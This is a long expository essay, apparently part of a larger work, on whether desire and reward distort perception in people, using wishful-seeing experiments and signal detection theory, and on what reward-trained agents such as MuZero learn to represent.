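*See What You Want to See* (Balcetis and Dunning, 2006) revived the subject with ambiguous pictures, such as a figure that could be the letter B or the number 13. The five experiments involved 412 volunteers at Cornell University, according to Live Science's *Desire Controls What We See, Study Finds*. In one experiment, volunteers looked at a drawing that could be a horse or a seal. Whether they saw a farm animal or a sea creature determined whether they would next drink fresh orange juice or a lumpy vegetable smoothie. People tended to report the animal that would get them their preferred drink.

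Volunteers who wanted juice had an obvious reason to lie about what they saw, so Balcetis and Dunning added less direct measures, including eye tracking and a word-recognition task. The results agreed with the volunteers' reports. They also found that participants were aware of only one reading of the picture while they looked at it. These checks make lying an unlikely explanation, but they do not show that the favoured reading came from the same visual input as the other one.

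Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, tested whether eye movements could explain such results. They showed the B-or-13 figure, the horse-or-seal figure and two other classic drawings to 16 people, who pressed a button whenever their reading of the picture switched. Their eyes moved first, by almost 300 milliseconds for the seal and by 67 for the B. When participants tried to hold one reading, where they looked depended on which one, although nobody had mentioned eye movements to them.

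In a further experiment, 24 people had to keep their eyes on a chosen spot while a picture appeared for about a third of a second. Where they looked influenced what they reported for three of the four drawings. The effect was not statistically significant for the horse-or-seal figure (p = 0.107), so the gaze explanation has the least support for one of the pictures used in the best-known work on wishful seeing. Wolf and colleagues offered no reward for either reading. They showed that gaze can change the reading and, with other stimuli, that reward can change gaze, but they did not test in a single experiment whether reward changes the reading by changing gaze.

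People have less control over what they see in binocular rivalry, where each eye receives a different picture. The viewer is aware of only one picture at a time and cannot consciously choose which appears first. Balcetis and Dunning later linked letters to winning money and numbers to losing it, and viewers tended to see first the picture they wanted to see. Wolf and colleagues note that shifts of gaze also precede switches in rivalry, but it is harder to see how a shift could determine which picture appears first.

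Even if desire does determine whether a person sees the figure as a B or a 13, the person has made no mistake, because both readings fit the figure equally well. This is closer to selection than to distortion, since the desire determines which of the available facts the person takes in. To show that desire distorts perception, an experiment needs a question with a right answer.

### Distance, hunger and faint symbols

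In 2010 Balcetis and Dunning reported that desirable objects look closer than undesirable ones. In one task, people tossed a beanbag at a gift card on the floor, and their throws fell shorter when the card was worth money. The valuable card may have looked nearer, or people may have thrown more cautiously because they could win something. The length of a throw doesn't show which explanation is right. Firestone and Scholl include the distance claim among those they reject. Wolf and colleagues also reject it, but they never measured distance, so their experiments bear on it only by analogy.

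Hunger appears to help people recognise words about food. In a 2012 experiment that Liao and colleagues cite as a typical demonstration of cognitive penetration, people saw masked words close to the threshold of awareness, and those who had fasted were more likely to perceive the food words than those who had eaten. But hungry people are probably already thinking about food, and someone with "cake" in mind can guess the word from a couple of letters without seeing them any better. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having people who have just eaten read recipes before the test. If they recognised food words as well as the hungry group did, thinking about food would be enough to produce the effect without any desire for it.

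A preregistered experiment by Wolf and colleagues also used faint symbols, but varied money instead of hunger. Sixty people looked for digits hidden in visual noise at two places on a screen. They earned points equal to the value of each digit they correctly detected, and one place usually contained higher digits. Participants were more inclined to report a digit at the valuable place. They also seemed slightly better at telling digits from noise there, scoring 0.63 against 0.45 on a standard measure of sensitivity, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Their eyes landed on average 0.3 degrees closer to the valuable place, and once Wolf and colleagues adjusted for this, no difference in sensitivity remained (p = 0.936).

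The result shows how a goal can improve perception without penetrating it. Gaze is a less convincing explanation for the food words, because someone trying to read a single word has nowhere better to look. A more likely alternative is that hungry people guess the words from memory, which the digit experiment does not test.

### Stimuli that used to pay

A feature that once earned a reward can also keep drawing attention long after the reward has stopped. In the usual experiment, people first earn money for finding a target of a certain colour, such as a red circle. Then the payments end and they search for an unusual shape instead, so colour no longer matters. They are still slower to find it when one of the other items is red.

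This can't be a biased report, since nobody asks about the red item, and it isn't wishful, since looking at the item gains nothing. Past reward has made the item harder to ignore, but as far as the experiment shows, it doesn't make the item look redder or closer to the target shape. This is the human effect that most resembles the influence of training on a machine, because a habit formed under one goal persists under another.

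Current rewards also guide where people look. In *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* (Wolf and Lappe, 2022), people had to look at a target while ignoring a distractor. The prospect of money made their eye movements both faster and more accurate, while the prospect of useful information or a famous face did not. These effects matter for perception because attention influences how well people see and, in some experiments, how things look. Cognitive penetration requires that attention be held fixed, so it is hard to demonstrate in an experiment that lets people look around freely.

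### A bet on faces and scenes

The most thorough test of whether wanting to see something changes perception is a 2019 brain-imaging experiment by researchers at Stanford University and two other universities. Thirty people lay in a scanner and looked at images that each blended a face with a scene. They earned 10 cents each time they correctly judged which was stronger.

Before each picture appeared, a supposed teammate bet 40 cents on whether it would contain more face or more scene. The participant gained 40 cents if the bet was right and lost 40 cents if it was wrong. The payoff depended on the actual picture, not on the participant's answer, and the bets were right exactly half the time. A participant who saw a bet on "face" therefore had a reason to hope for a face but no reason to answer "face".

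This payment scheme is the experiment's main strength. Many experiments pay more for correctly reporting one category than the other, so a person who is unsure does well to choose the better-paid one. That choice is a sensible gamble and isn't evidence about perception. In the betting experiment, doing this could only lose them money.

Participants still leaned towards the category they hoped for. Reading the word "face" on the screen might have made them think of faces, so in half of the runs an opponent placed the bet, and participants lost money if the opponent was right. In those runs, they leaned away from the category the opponent bet on, so the bias followed what they wanted, not the word they had read. Participants with a stronger bias earned less (r = −0.49). A second group of 28 people, tested outside the scanner, showed the same pattern of choices.

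### Evidence gathering and readiness to respond

To find the source of the bias, the researchers used a *drift diffusion model*, which treats a decision as a noisy running total of evidence. Here, the total rises with evidence for a scene and falls with evidence for a face, and the person answers when it reaches an upper or lower limit. Wanting to see one of them could move the starting point closer to that answer's limit, so that the answer needs less evidence. The researchers interpreted this as response bias. Wanting could also change the *drift rate*, the average speed at which the total moves, so that the same picture supplies more evidence for the desired answer. They interpreted this as perceptual bias.

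Suppose the limits are a distance a apart, the total starts at a fraction z of the way up, the drift rate is v and the noise has a standard size of one. The probability of answering "scene" is then

P(scene) = (1 − e^(−2vza)) / (1 − e^(−2va)),

or simply z when v is zero. For a perfectly even blend, an unbiased person has v = 0 and z = 0.5 and answers "scene" half the time. Moving the starting point to z = 0.6 raises this to 60 percent. Keeping the start at 0.5 and changing the drift rate to 0.2, with a = 2, also gives 60 percent.

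Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish the two biases, but response times can. An advantage at the start matters most for quick answers and fades as evidence accumulates, while a bias in the drift rate affects slow answers as much as fast ones. The researchers fitted both to the data. For the drift rate they used

v = β₀ + β₁M + β₂S,

where S is the percentage of scene in the picture and M is +1 when the person hopes for a scene and −1 when the person hopes for a face. A positive β₁ means that hope alone moves the total towards the desired answer.

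The model with both biases fitted best, with a score of 12,535, where lower is better. The model with drift bias alone was only slightly worse at 12,546, while the model with starting-point bias alone scored 12,619 and the model with no bias scored 12,735. The estimate of the drift bias, β₁, was 0.092, with a 95 percent interval from 0.015 to 0.168. The evidence for the starting-point bias was weaker because its interval, from −0.003 to 0.105, included zero.

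### What the brain scans add

A biased drift rate does not have to come from perception. If a person becomes readier to answer "face" during a trial, their response times will look much the same as if they had taken in more evidence for a face. Wolf and colleagues add that reward also changes drift rates in tasks where people choose movements rather than judge what they see. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot, 2019) found that people who sampled evidence about whether they were in a good or a bad situation needed less evidence to conclude that it was good than that it was bad. So wanting something to be true can bias how people accumulate evidence for it, even if it does not change what they see.

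The 2019 researchers used the scanner because they accepted that the drift rate was not enough on its own. They trained a classifier to tell from activity in the visual areas whether a person was looking at a clear face or a clear scene, much as a probe reads a fact from a network's activations. When they applied it to the blends, it gave a slightly higher probability that participants were looking at a scene when they hoped for one (p = 0.04). The shift was concentrated in the participants with the most biased answers, and across participants it correlated with the bias in drift rate but not with the bias in starting point. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating reward, correlated with the starting-point bias instead, and it rose before the picture appeared.

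These results make it unlikely that participants merely pressed the button they preferred, because their visual areas also responded differently to the pictures. But that difference could still have come from what their eyes took in, since each blend stayed on the screen for four seconds, long enough for many eye movements. Regions that control attention were also more active when participants gave the answer they hoped for, and the researchers suggested that shifts of attention might produce part of the effect.

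Wolf and colleagues showed that where people look can have a similar effect by itself. They used blends of a face and a house instead of a face and a scene. A blend seemed evenly balanced at 43 percent face when people looked between the face's eyes, and at 49 percent face when they looked at a prominent feature of the house. Most of the blends in the betting experiment were within 15 percentage points of an even mixture, so a shift of six points could easily change an answer.

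Combining modelling and imaging thus distinguishes a readiness to respond that exists before the picture appears from an effect that occurs while the person is looking at it, but does not show whether that effect is a change in perception or in attention. A later review, *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing*, nevertheless argues that motivation biases both perception and action through distinct neural systems.

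### Following a dot with the eyes

Wolf and colleagues wanted a measure of perception that did not depend on what people said, so they measured the smooth eye movements people make when following a moving object. The speed of these movements tends to match how fast the object seems to move. Twenty people followed two dots, one after the other, and judged which was faster. When there was no special reward, their eye speed agreed closely with their answers (r = 0.95).

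The experimenters then paid 10 cents for correctly choosing one of the dots and only 1 cent for correctly choosing the other. Answers were strongly biased towards the dot that paid more, averaging 1.75 on an index where zero means no bias. Eye movements showed almost no bias, averaging 0.04. Participants apparently saw the speeds much as before and changed their answers.

This is good evidence that a reward can bias reports without biasing perception, but it is a weaker reply to the betting experiment than Wolf and colleagues suggest. Their payments gave unsure participants a good reason to choose the dot that paid more, but the bets on faces and scenes gave no such reason to favor an answer. Wanting might work differently when the answer can't bring the reward. With 20 people, the average for eye movements is also uncertain by about 0.9 in either direction, so a perceptual bias half as large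 as the bias in the answers remains possible. Eye movements and perceived speed can also differ in some conditions. A more direct test would keep the bets, have participants hold their gaze on one spot and measure perception without relying on reports.

### From directed attention to distortion

The clearest case of directed attention is that stimuli that once brought a reward capture people's attention. The slight advantage for valuable digits is the next clearest, because it disappeared when the analysis took gaze into account. Wishful readings of ambiguous figures are probably also a case of directed attention, but this is less certain because no experiment has shown that reward shifts people's gaze and that this shift changes how they read the figure.

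The judgements of moving dots are the clearest case of biased responses. Hasegawa's coin results and those of Liao and colleagues look like interference between answers, with memory contributing in some cases, and the original coin study is too confounded to show much more than that. Hungry people may do better with food words because of guessing, and people may throw short of a gift card out of caution. Both explanations are plausible but untested.

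Only the experiment with bets on faces and scenes comes close to showing that desire distorts perception. Participants made errors in the direction of their hopes and lost money as a result, and their visual activity shifted the same way. Until someone repeats the experiment with gaze and attention controlled, directed attention remains the simpler explanation. Other experiments have shown that reward affects where people look, and that where they look changes what they see in such pictures.

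## How can a change in seeing be told apart from a change in judging or reporting?

Psychologists use the term *top-down effects* for influences of thoughts, wants, moods or plans on what a person sees. Firestone and Scholl argue that everything a person sees, including conscious visual experience, is free of such effects, whereas Pylyshyn had argued this only for early vision. They sort the flaws they find in reports of top-down effects into six kinds, which they call pitfalls. For each pitfall, they describe at least one well-known experiment that they or another laboratory repeated with a small change, after which the result no longer made sense as a change in seeing.

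### The El Greco fallacy

The first pitfall is looking only for results that would confirm a hypothesis. If a mood really changes how things look, its effect should disappear in some experiments, but researchers rarely run them. Firestone and Scholl got the idea for such experiments from an old mistake about art.

A distortion in what someone sees affects a copy as much as the original, so the two errors cancel out. The severe astigmatism that one theory attributed to El Greco therefore can't explain why he painted people with oddly long bodies. Suppose it made everything look 20 percent too tall to him. A model 180 centimetres tall would have looked 216 centimetres tall, but so would a life-size figure on his canvas. The figure would already have matched the model, so he would have had no reason to make it longer.

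Many perception experiments also ask people to match one thing to another. In one, people who held a wide rod across their bodies judged the gap between two poles to be narrower, supposedly because the rod made the gap harder to walk through. They gave their judgement by telling an experimenter how far to pull out a measuring tape. If the rod multiplies the apparent width of a gap w by a factor k below 1 and does not affect the tape, people will set the tape to

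m = kw.

With a gap of 80 centimetres and an invented k of 0.95, that is 76 centimetres. Firestone and Scholl first obtained the original result themselves, as they reported in *"Top-Down" Effects Where None Should Be Found* (2014). They then replaced the tape with a second pair of poles, which the experimenter moved until the two gaps seemed equal. A rod that makes gaps look narrower should do so to both of them, so that

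km = kw, and therefore m = w.

If the rod was affecting people's answers by changing how gaps looked, those holding it should have set the second gap to the full 80 centimetres. They again made it too narrow, so the rod was affecting their answers in some other way.

The second experiment tested a report that a room looks darker to people who have just recalled doing something unethical. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A New Look at Perception (Thank you, El Greco)*, the original volunteers rated the room's brightness from 1 to 7, and Firestone and Scholl replaced the numbers with seven patches of grey. If guilt darkened everything a person sees, it would darken the patches too, and guilty people should have picked the same patch as anyone else, but they picked a darker one.

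One group of critics objected that people meant to walk through the first gap but not the second, so the rod might have made only the first look narrower. Firestone and Scholl replied that they had asked participants to imagine walking through both gaps on every trial. Another limitation is that the rod might have changed both how the gap looked and what people said about it. The change in looks would then cancel out, and the change in what they said would remain. To rule this out, a researcher would have to show that the effect is as large with the second pair of poles as with the tape.

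### Judgement, demand and differences between pictures

The second pitfall is to mistake a judgement for a perception. In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one. In a later experiment, some participants had to say how far away the target "visually appears", and others how far away they felt it was, taking everything into account. The heavy ball increased the estimates only in the second group. The first experimenters had not specified which kind of distance they meant, so their participants could have answered either question.

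The third pitfall is that participants may work out what an experimenter expects and answer accordingly. In a famous experiment, people who wore a heavy backpack judged a hill to be steeper. Another laboratory told participants that the backpack held equipment for monitoring them during the climb, and the effect disappeared. Without this explanation, many participants had guessed the hypothesis, and only they had shown the effect. Firestone, in *Précis of "Cognition does not affect perception"*, describes a similar control for the rod. When he told participants that the rod was there to help them keep their balance, like a tightrope walker's pole, they no longer judged the gap to be narrower.

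Strategy can affect an answer in much the same way. In the beanbag experiment, people may have thrown short of a valuable gift card because they feared the bag would bounce past it. When people in a follow-up had to hit the card directly instead of landing the bag closest to it, they threw farther. This supports the explanation that the short throws reflected caution, although supporters of the original result complain that the follow-up did not reproduce it.

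The fourth pitfall arises when experimenters compare different pictures. A photograph of a Black man's face looks darker than one of a White man's face even when the two have the same average brightness. Many philosophers and psychologists took this as strong evidence that beliefs about race affect vision. Firestone and Scholl blurred both pictures until most viewers thought the faces belonged to people of the same race. Those viewers still judged the picture made from the Black face to be darker. Features such as shine and the position of shadows were evidently enough to produce a difference.

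The original researchers answered that viewers could still guess the races of the blurred faces more often than chance when made to choose between "Black" and "White". Firestone and Scholl then showed 100 people a black square and a white square and asked which was African-American and which Caucasian. All 100 gave the expected answer, although nobody thinks that squares have a race. So a correct forced guess does not show that viewers had noticed race in the blurred faces. Firestone and Scholl accept that the blurring experiment leaves open whether race adds something to the effect in the original photographs.

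### Attention and memory

The fifth pitfall is to overlook changes in attention. Golfers who putt well tend to judge the hole as larger, which some psychologists interpret as an effect of skill on vision. When experimenters hid the hole as the player struck the ball, the effect disappeared. Other experiments have found that things look larger when people attend to them, so good golfers may attend more to the hole. Firestone and Scholl say this pitfall has less experimental support than the others because few researchers have tested the role of attention directly.

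The sixth concerns memory. To recognise a word, a person has to see it and find a match for it in memory. In one experiment, people recognised words related to morality more accurately than other words when each flashed on a screen for about a twentieth of a second. The experimenters concluded that human vision gives priority to moral matters. But "law", "crime" and "jail" are related to each other, while the comparison words, such as "steel" and "house", are not. Reading one word makes related words easier to retrieve from memory, whatever they are about.

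Firestone and Scholl therefore repeated the experiment with words about clothes, such as "robe" and "slippers", and then with words about transport. The advantage was 8.6 percent for clothes, 4.3 percent for transport and 3.9 percent for moral words, so it is hard to attribute the effect to vision giving priority to morality. The critics pointed out that Firestone and Scholl had not assigned people at random to the three experiments, but the original conclusion could still hold only if a difference between the groups had hidden a special advantage for moral words.

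These controls undermine particular experiments, but most of the hundreds of reported effects have not been tested this way, so some may still be real. Lupyan (2017), in *Not even wrong*, agrees that confounds spoil some of the work but rejects the conclusion that no reported effect is real. It is fair to ask supporters of any one experiment to rule out the familiar alternative explanations, but the general claim that cognition never affects perception needs more evidence than a list of alternatives that might apply.

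### Sensitivity and criterion

*Signal detection theory* is the standard way to separate how well people can distinguish two things from how willing they are to give one of the answers. Suppose a prospector sorts lumps by eye. He calls 84 percent of the gold lumps "gold", which are his hits, and 16 percent of the brass ones, which are his false alarms. If H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, his *sensitivity* is

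d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and his *criterion* is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It is about 1 for 84 percent and about −1 for 16 percent, so his sensitivity is about 2 and his criterion is 0. A negative criterion would mean he leaned towards answering "gold".

| | Gold called "gold" | Brass called "gold" | Sensitivity | Criterion |
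|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| After he comes to want gold | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| After he buys better glasses | 93% | 7% | 3 | 0 |

Wanting gold and buying glasses both help him to find more of it. Only the glasses help him to distinguish it from brass.

The table doesn't show that wanting gold changed only his answers, because a change in his perception could have produced the same results. Suppose each lump gives him an impression of goldness, which averages 0 for brass and 2 for gold and varies with a standard deviation of 1. At first, he says "gold" whenever the impression exceeds 1. If wanting gold makes him less strict, and he now says "gold" above 0.5, he will have 93 percent hits and 31 percent false alarms. If he instead keeps his old threshold but every lump looks half a unit more golden, the averages become 0.5 and 2.5, and he will have the same hits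 and false alarms. The table therefore can't distinguish the first change, which is report bias, from the second, which is distortion.

So the usual measure of sensitivity cannot detect a distortion that affects all the lumps equally. Vetter, Badde and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating cognitive penetrability of perception across the senses*, give a similar example about touch: if knowledge made every surface feel a little rougher, people might be no better or worse at telling surfaces apart. They suggest also measuring response times and confidence. People are slowest and least confident about the lumps that look to them halfway between gold and brass. If wanting gold has changed how lumps look, different lumps should now look halfway, and people should be slowest and least confident about those instead. Vetter and colleagues expect a response bias alone to have hardly any effect on response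 times. But it would have an effect if a person can be ready to say "gold" before the lump appears, since readiness makes some answers faster, as the drift diffusion model predicts.

The psychologists Xie and Zhang faced this problem when they studied whether positive thoughts make things look brighter. Sensitivity was about the same after positive and negative thoughts, but people were more inclined to answer "brighter" after positive ones. Xie and Zhang then found that people's pupils shrank less in response to the light after positive thoughts, and concluded that the light really did look brighter. But a wider pupil lets in more light, and if that explains the effect, the thoughts changed the input to vision and may not have changed how the visual system processed it.

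An increase in sensitivity can also have more than one explanation. Vinson, Abney and colleagues note in *Perception, As You Make It* that attention raises sensitivity. Reminding people what they are looking for can raise it too, by making a faint picture easier to match with something in memory. A person who becomes more sensitive makes fewer mistakes, so the change is the opposite of wishful seeing.

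### Whether steering attention counts

Firestone and Scholl argue that attention selects the input, and vision then processes that input in the same way whatever the reason for selecting it. They compare a shift of attention to switching off the lights. The room looks dark whether somebody touched the switch on purpose or by accident, so the intention matters only through its effect on the light. Similarly, a flower may look clearer when a person chooses to attend to it, but it will look just as clear if a noise draws their attention to it.

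The comparison works best for attention to a place. People can also attend to a feature, such as anything red, or to one of two overlapping objects. The philosopher Dustin Stokes argues that these kinds of attention are part of perception itself. He relies on *biased competition* models, in which the things in view compete for processing within the visual system and attention biases the competition toward some of them. If he is right, deciding to look for red things directly changes a perceptual process.

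Firestone and Scholl reply that attending to a feature is like looking through a tinted lens, which also makes some features stand out. But they too place attention on the perceptual side of the boundary between perception and thought. This is awkward, because an intention that controls part of perception seems to influence perception. They answer that vision scientists have long studied such effects and that these do not threaten the usual picture of the mind. That answer addresses how important the influence is but does not show that it is absent.

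An experiment could narrow the disagreement by making one group want red things and using an unrelated task to draw another group's attention to red equally strongly. If red things looked the same to both groups, wanting would have no effect except through attention, as Firestone and Scholl maintain. Stokes could still count this as an influence of thought on perception if attention changed processing within vision. If red things looked different to the two groups, wanting would have an effect of its own, and Firestone and Scholl would be wrong.

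Stokes (2023) writes in *Defending the malleability of perception* that a person's training and goals can determine which objective features of the world the person perceives. This effect is clearly selection. A goalkeeper and a sports doctor who watch the same kick notice different things about it, and both are right about what they notice. Such examples therefore don't support the idea that wanting something makes people see it where it is absent.

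### Feedback in the brain

Vinson and colleagues object more generally that no perceptual task is free of thought. Even someone who only has to detect a line must understand the instructions, remember them and decide what to look for. This is true, but an experimenter can keep the instructions the same and change one other thing, as in the controls with the backpack and the poles.

Those who think knowledge can change what people see also point to the anatomy of the brain. The first visual area of the cortex, V1, receives signals back from many other regions, including auditory areas and the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. Firestone and Scholl answer that theories based on such feedback "allow everything but demand nothing", because they fit both the cases in which knowledge seems to change what people see and the many illusions that persist even when people know about them. One commentator,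 Gur, adds that the feedback may be too coarse to alter fine detail. Cells in V1 respond to tiny parts of the scene, while the cells that send signals back to them respond to areas at least as wide as a palm at arm's length.

Much of the feedback also comes from other visual areas, and so may carry only visual information. Burnston and Cohen describe how a square that moves at a steady speed over black and white stripes seems to speed up and slow down as its contrast with the background changes. The visual system evidently uses contrast to estimate speed, but this isn't evidence either way about whether it uses beliefs or desires. To show that it does, a researcher would have to change a belief or desire and find a matching change in what the visual areas represent.

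### Differences between the senses

Vinson and colleagues' most striking example is *sine-wave speech*, a recording of a spoken sentence reduced to a few whistling tones. Most people hear it as squeaks until they learn what the sentence is. They then hear it as speech and can't fully go back to hearing squeaks. Firestone and Scholl reply that their claim is only about vision, which leaves open whether the answer differs between senses.

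Vetter and colleagues conclude that cognition does penetrate perception. They don't count shifts of attention to a place as cognitive penetration, but they allow attention to features and objects, so they agree with Stokes on the disputed point. They find strong evidence of penetration in vision, hearing, smell, pain and some kinds of touch, and evidence against it in balance and *proprioception*, the sense of where one's limbs are. They think the evidence on taste is still incomplete.

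The case for smell includes an experiment in which a mixture of two acids smelled of cheese to participants when it was labeled "parmesan cheese" and of vomit when it was labeled "vomit". For pain, fake treatments reduce both the pain people report and activity in regions that process painful stimuli early on. For vision, the evidence comes from photographs reduced to black and white blotches, which are hard to make sense of. After people see the full photograph, they become more sensitive to faint edges in the blotches, even when the experimenters control attention.

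Experimenters can disturb people's sense of balance by passing a weak current behind their ears, which makes them feel that they are moving and causes them to sway. They sway just as much when they know the current is coming, or switch it on themselves. A rubber hand can fool proprioception, the sense of where one's body is. If an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the person's own hidden hand, the person feels the hidden hand to be closer to the rubber one than it is. This error persists even when the rubber hand is in a position no real hand could take.

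Vetter and colleagues suggest that knowledge helps most when the input is ambiguous, as it often is in vision and smell, whereas the inner ear signals head movement directly. That would fit Bayes' rule, in which a prior has more influence when the observation is less certain. They also warn that researchers have studied some senses far more than others, which may explain part of the pattern.

Like the bets on faces and scenes, the brain evidence counts more against response bias than against other explanations. In one experiment, activity in the first visual areas differed depending on whether people had to classify the same picture as a dog or as a mammal. But Firestone and Scholl note that these areas also take part in imagery, memory and the processing of reward, so a change there might come from any of these. Nearly all the evidence in the review concerns people's knowledge, expectations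 or tasks, so it does little to show that wanting something to be true makes it look true.

### Perceptual learning

People can also become better at seeing something over months or years through *perceptual learning*, a lasting change in perception that comes from experience. This resembles training-time influence on a network. A bird watcher first identifies a species by thinking about its markings and later recognises it at a glance. Everyone agrees that she has changed, but people disagree about whether her knowledge changed her perception or merely led her to look at more birds.

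Stokes thinks knowledge does more than that. Experts such as radiologists learn categories and facts as they practise, and he argues that exposure to the same images without this teaching is often not enough. Their skill also tends not to transfer to equally complex tasks in other fields. A reader of his essay objected that learning a bird's name might just motivate someone to practise, or that an interest in birds might cause both the knowledge and the sharper perception. Stokes answers that different kinds of expertise may work in different ways, and that his argument doesn't require all of them to be cases of cognitive penetration.

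Firestone and Scholl argue that a visual system sealed off from the rest of the mind can still learn from its own input. In some ambiguous drawings, people tend to see a familiar shape, such as a woman's profile, as the object and the rest as background. This tendency disappears when the drawing is upside down, even if people know what it shows, so it seems to depend on outlines that the visual system has often processed.

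When people adjust a picture of a banana until it looks grey, they make it slightly blue, as if a truly grey banana looked yellow to them. It may look yellow because their visual systems have processed thousands of yellow bananas. Or people may remove too much yellow to be safe because they know that bananas are yellow. Firestone and Scholl propose showing people the bluish banana next to a grey patch and a bluish patch. If the banana really looks grey to them, they should say that it matches the grey patch.

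The best way to separate the effects of teaching from those of exposure is to give everyone the same stimuli and change only which differences matter. An experiment that Vetter and colleagues cite comes close to this. After people learned to sort new sounds into categories, researchers could read the differences between categories from activity in the auditory cortex, but not other differences in the same sounds that were irrelevant to the task. Training on the task seems to have determined which differences the brain encoded, since exposure alone would not explain why it favoured the relevant ones. The experiment does not show whether a new task could change the encoding immediately.

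### Questions for a claim about a machine

Suppose somebody claims that the gold robot perceives brass as gold because gold earns it points. To assess the claim, we need to know whether its camera recorded the same image as it would have under another goal, and whether the network processed the same parts of that image. We also need to know whether the evidence is the robot's answer or a state inside the network, and if it is a state, at which layer. Another question is whether the network confuses the two metals or still separates them but places both nearer to gold. If a probe detected no change, it matters whether the researchers trained it afresh under the new goal, because such a probe could cancel out a uniform shift, as the second pair of poles did.

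Something else that changed along with the goal may also explain the effect. Merely mentioning gold might have had the same effect as making it the goal, or the system might have inferred which answer the experimenter expected. Another check is whether a robot that earned points for brass would make the opposite mistake. If the change came about in training, the reward may have caused it directly, or the robot may have filmed more gold because it kept returning to the places where gold was.

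## What does training on reward lead an agent to encode, and what to leave out?

An agent that learns only from reward has no reason to encode anything that never affects its reward. Suppose the gold robot is in a maze with one nugget, and it earns one point on the step that takes it there. If it always follows the shortest route, a place d steps from the nugget has the value

V = γ^(d−1).

With γ = 0.9, every place three steps from the nugget has a value of 0.81. These places may be at opposite ends of the maze, with different walls around them, but a network that only has to output values could put them all in the same internal state without making a mistake. Choosing a move takes more information, because the nugget may be to the left of one place and to the right of another.

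In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that goals generally create categories. For example, someone who only wants to reach the park can treat all routes there as equivalent, but someone who also wants coffee has to distinguish the routes that pass a café. They point out that in standard reinforcement learning, the designer specifies the agent's description of the world separately from the reward. This separation is less complete for a deep network, which receives images supplied by the designer but learns its own internal description of them, partly from reward.

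### Models that agree about value

An agent that plans ahead needs a *model* of its environment, a learned function that predicts the next state and the reward for each action. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked how accurate such a model has to be. Take a *policy* π, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a function v that gives each state a number. One step of the value calculation is

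(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s,a) + γv(s′)],

where a is the action that π chooses in state s, and s′ is the state that follows. Every model has its own version of T_π, since it makes its own predictions about r and s′. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if their versions give the same result for every policy and every function in those sets.

Suppose the left door of a corridor opens into a blue room and the right door into a red one, and both rooms are three steps from the nugget. A model that predicts a red room behind the left door is wrong. But both rooms have a value of 0.81, so opening the left door has a value of 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, under both the false model and the true one. The two models are value equivalent for this goal. Now suppose the robot also needs to recharge, and the charger is one step from the blue room and five from the red one.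 For recharging, the blue room has a value of 1 and the red room 0.66. The false model is not value equivalent for this goal, because it gives opening the left door a value of 0.59 instead of 0.9.

Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies or functions never enlarges the set of equivalent models and can shrink it until only the true model remains. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, where the agent already knows the rewards, four suitable policies and ten suitable functions are enough to identify the true model. This suggests that an agent with many goals may need a more complete model. The researchers recommend stopping well before the set narrows to the true model. As in rational inattention, limited capacity is better used to model what affects decisions. In their experiments with a small grid world, a catching game and a balancing task, models fitted to value calculations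 led to better performance than models of the same size fitted to predict the next state. The advantage was greatest when the models were very small.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) then relaxed the requirement so that a model only has to give the correct value function for each policy. Many different models can meet this requirement, even when it covers every possible policy. If some part of the state never affects value, such as the picture in the background, the model can predict anything about it. A policy that is optimal in any of these models is still optimal in the real environment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this kind of model a "task-relevant misspecification", because it is right about value even where it is wrong about what the agent will observe.

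Such errors go slightly beyond selection, since the model represents the room's colour and gets it wrong. But here the robot loses no more reward for mistaking blue for red than for mistaking red for blue, so its goal allows the mistake but doesn't cause it.

### When reward reveals the whole state

Under some conditions, an agent has to encode the full state of the system to predict its reward. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, studied the control problem behind the separation principle, but with a controller that does not know the system's equations and learns a representation only by predicting the total cost over the next several steps. They proved that, with enough data, the controller approximately recovers the same state estimate as the Kalman filter, up to a change of coordinates.

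The proof requires every part of the state to affect the cost sooner or later. If the robot is penalised for being far from its target but not for moving fast, it still has to encode its speed, because speed determines how far away it will be later. It would have no such reason to encode the colour of the river bank. The goal also affects the scale of each variable in the code. If a unit of position adds four times as much to the total cost as a unit of speed, the learned code stretches position twice as much as speed. This loses no information, but a network or probe that reads the code with limited precision would read position more accurately.

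This result may not carry over to deep networks. Positions two metres to the left and right of the target have the same cost, so a deep network that predicts cost could give both the same code, as in the maze. The controller that Tian and colleagues analyse can't, because its code is a linear function of its measurements and actions. A linear function that gave opposite positions the same code would have to ignore position altogether.

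### MuZero's model of its games

DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, is the best-known program that learns a model from value. It matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi, and also learned to play Atari video games. One network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third outputs the value of a hidden state and a *policy prior*, which gives a probability for each move. Before each move, MuZero uses all three networks to search through sequences of possible moves.

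In training, MuZero runs its model for several steps along a recorded game. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted value with a better estimate, and the policy prior with the moves the search preferred. The *Survey* points out that the transition from one hidden state to the next has no target of its own, so an imagined hidden state need not correspond to the next board as long as the predicted reward, value and policy are accurate.

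He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how closely this training achieves value equivalence. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout, and compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned. The errors were close to zero over short sequences but grew over longer ones, even for the agent's own policy. They were also larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the first two tasks, models from early in training were very inaccurate at evaluating the policies the same agent acquired later.

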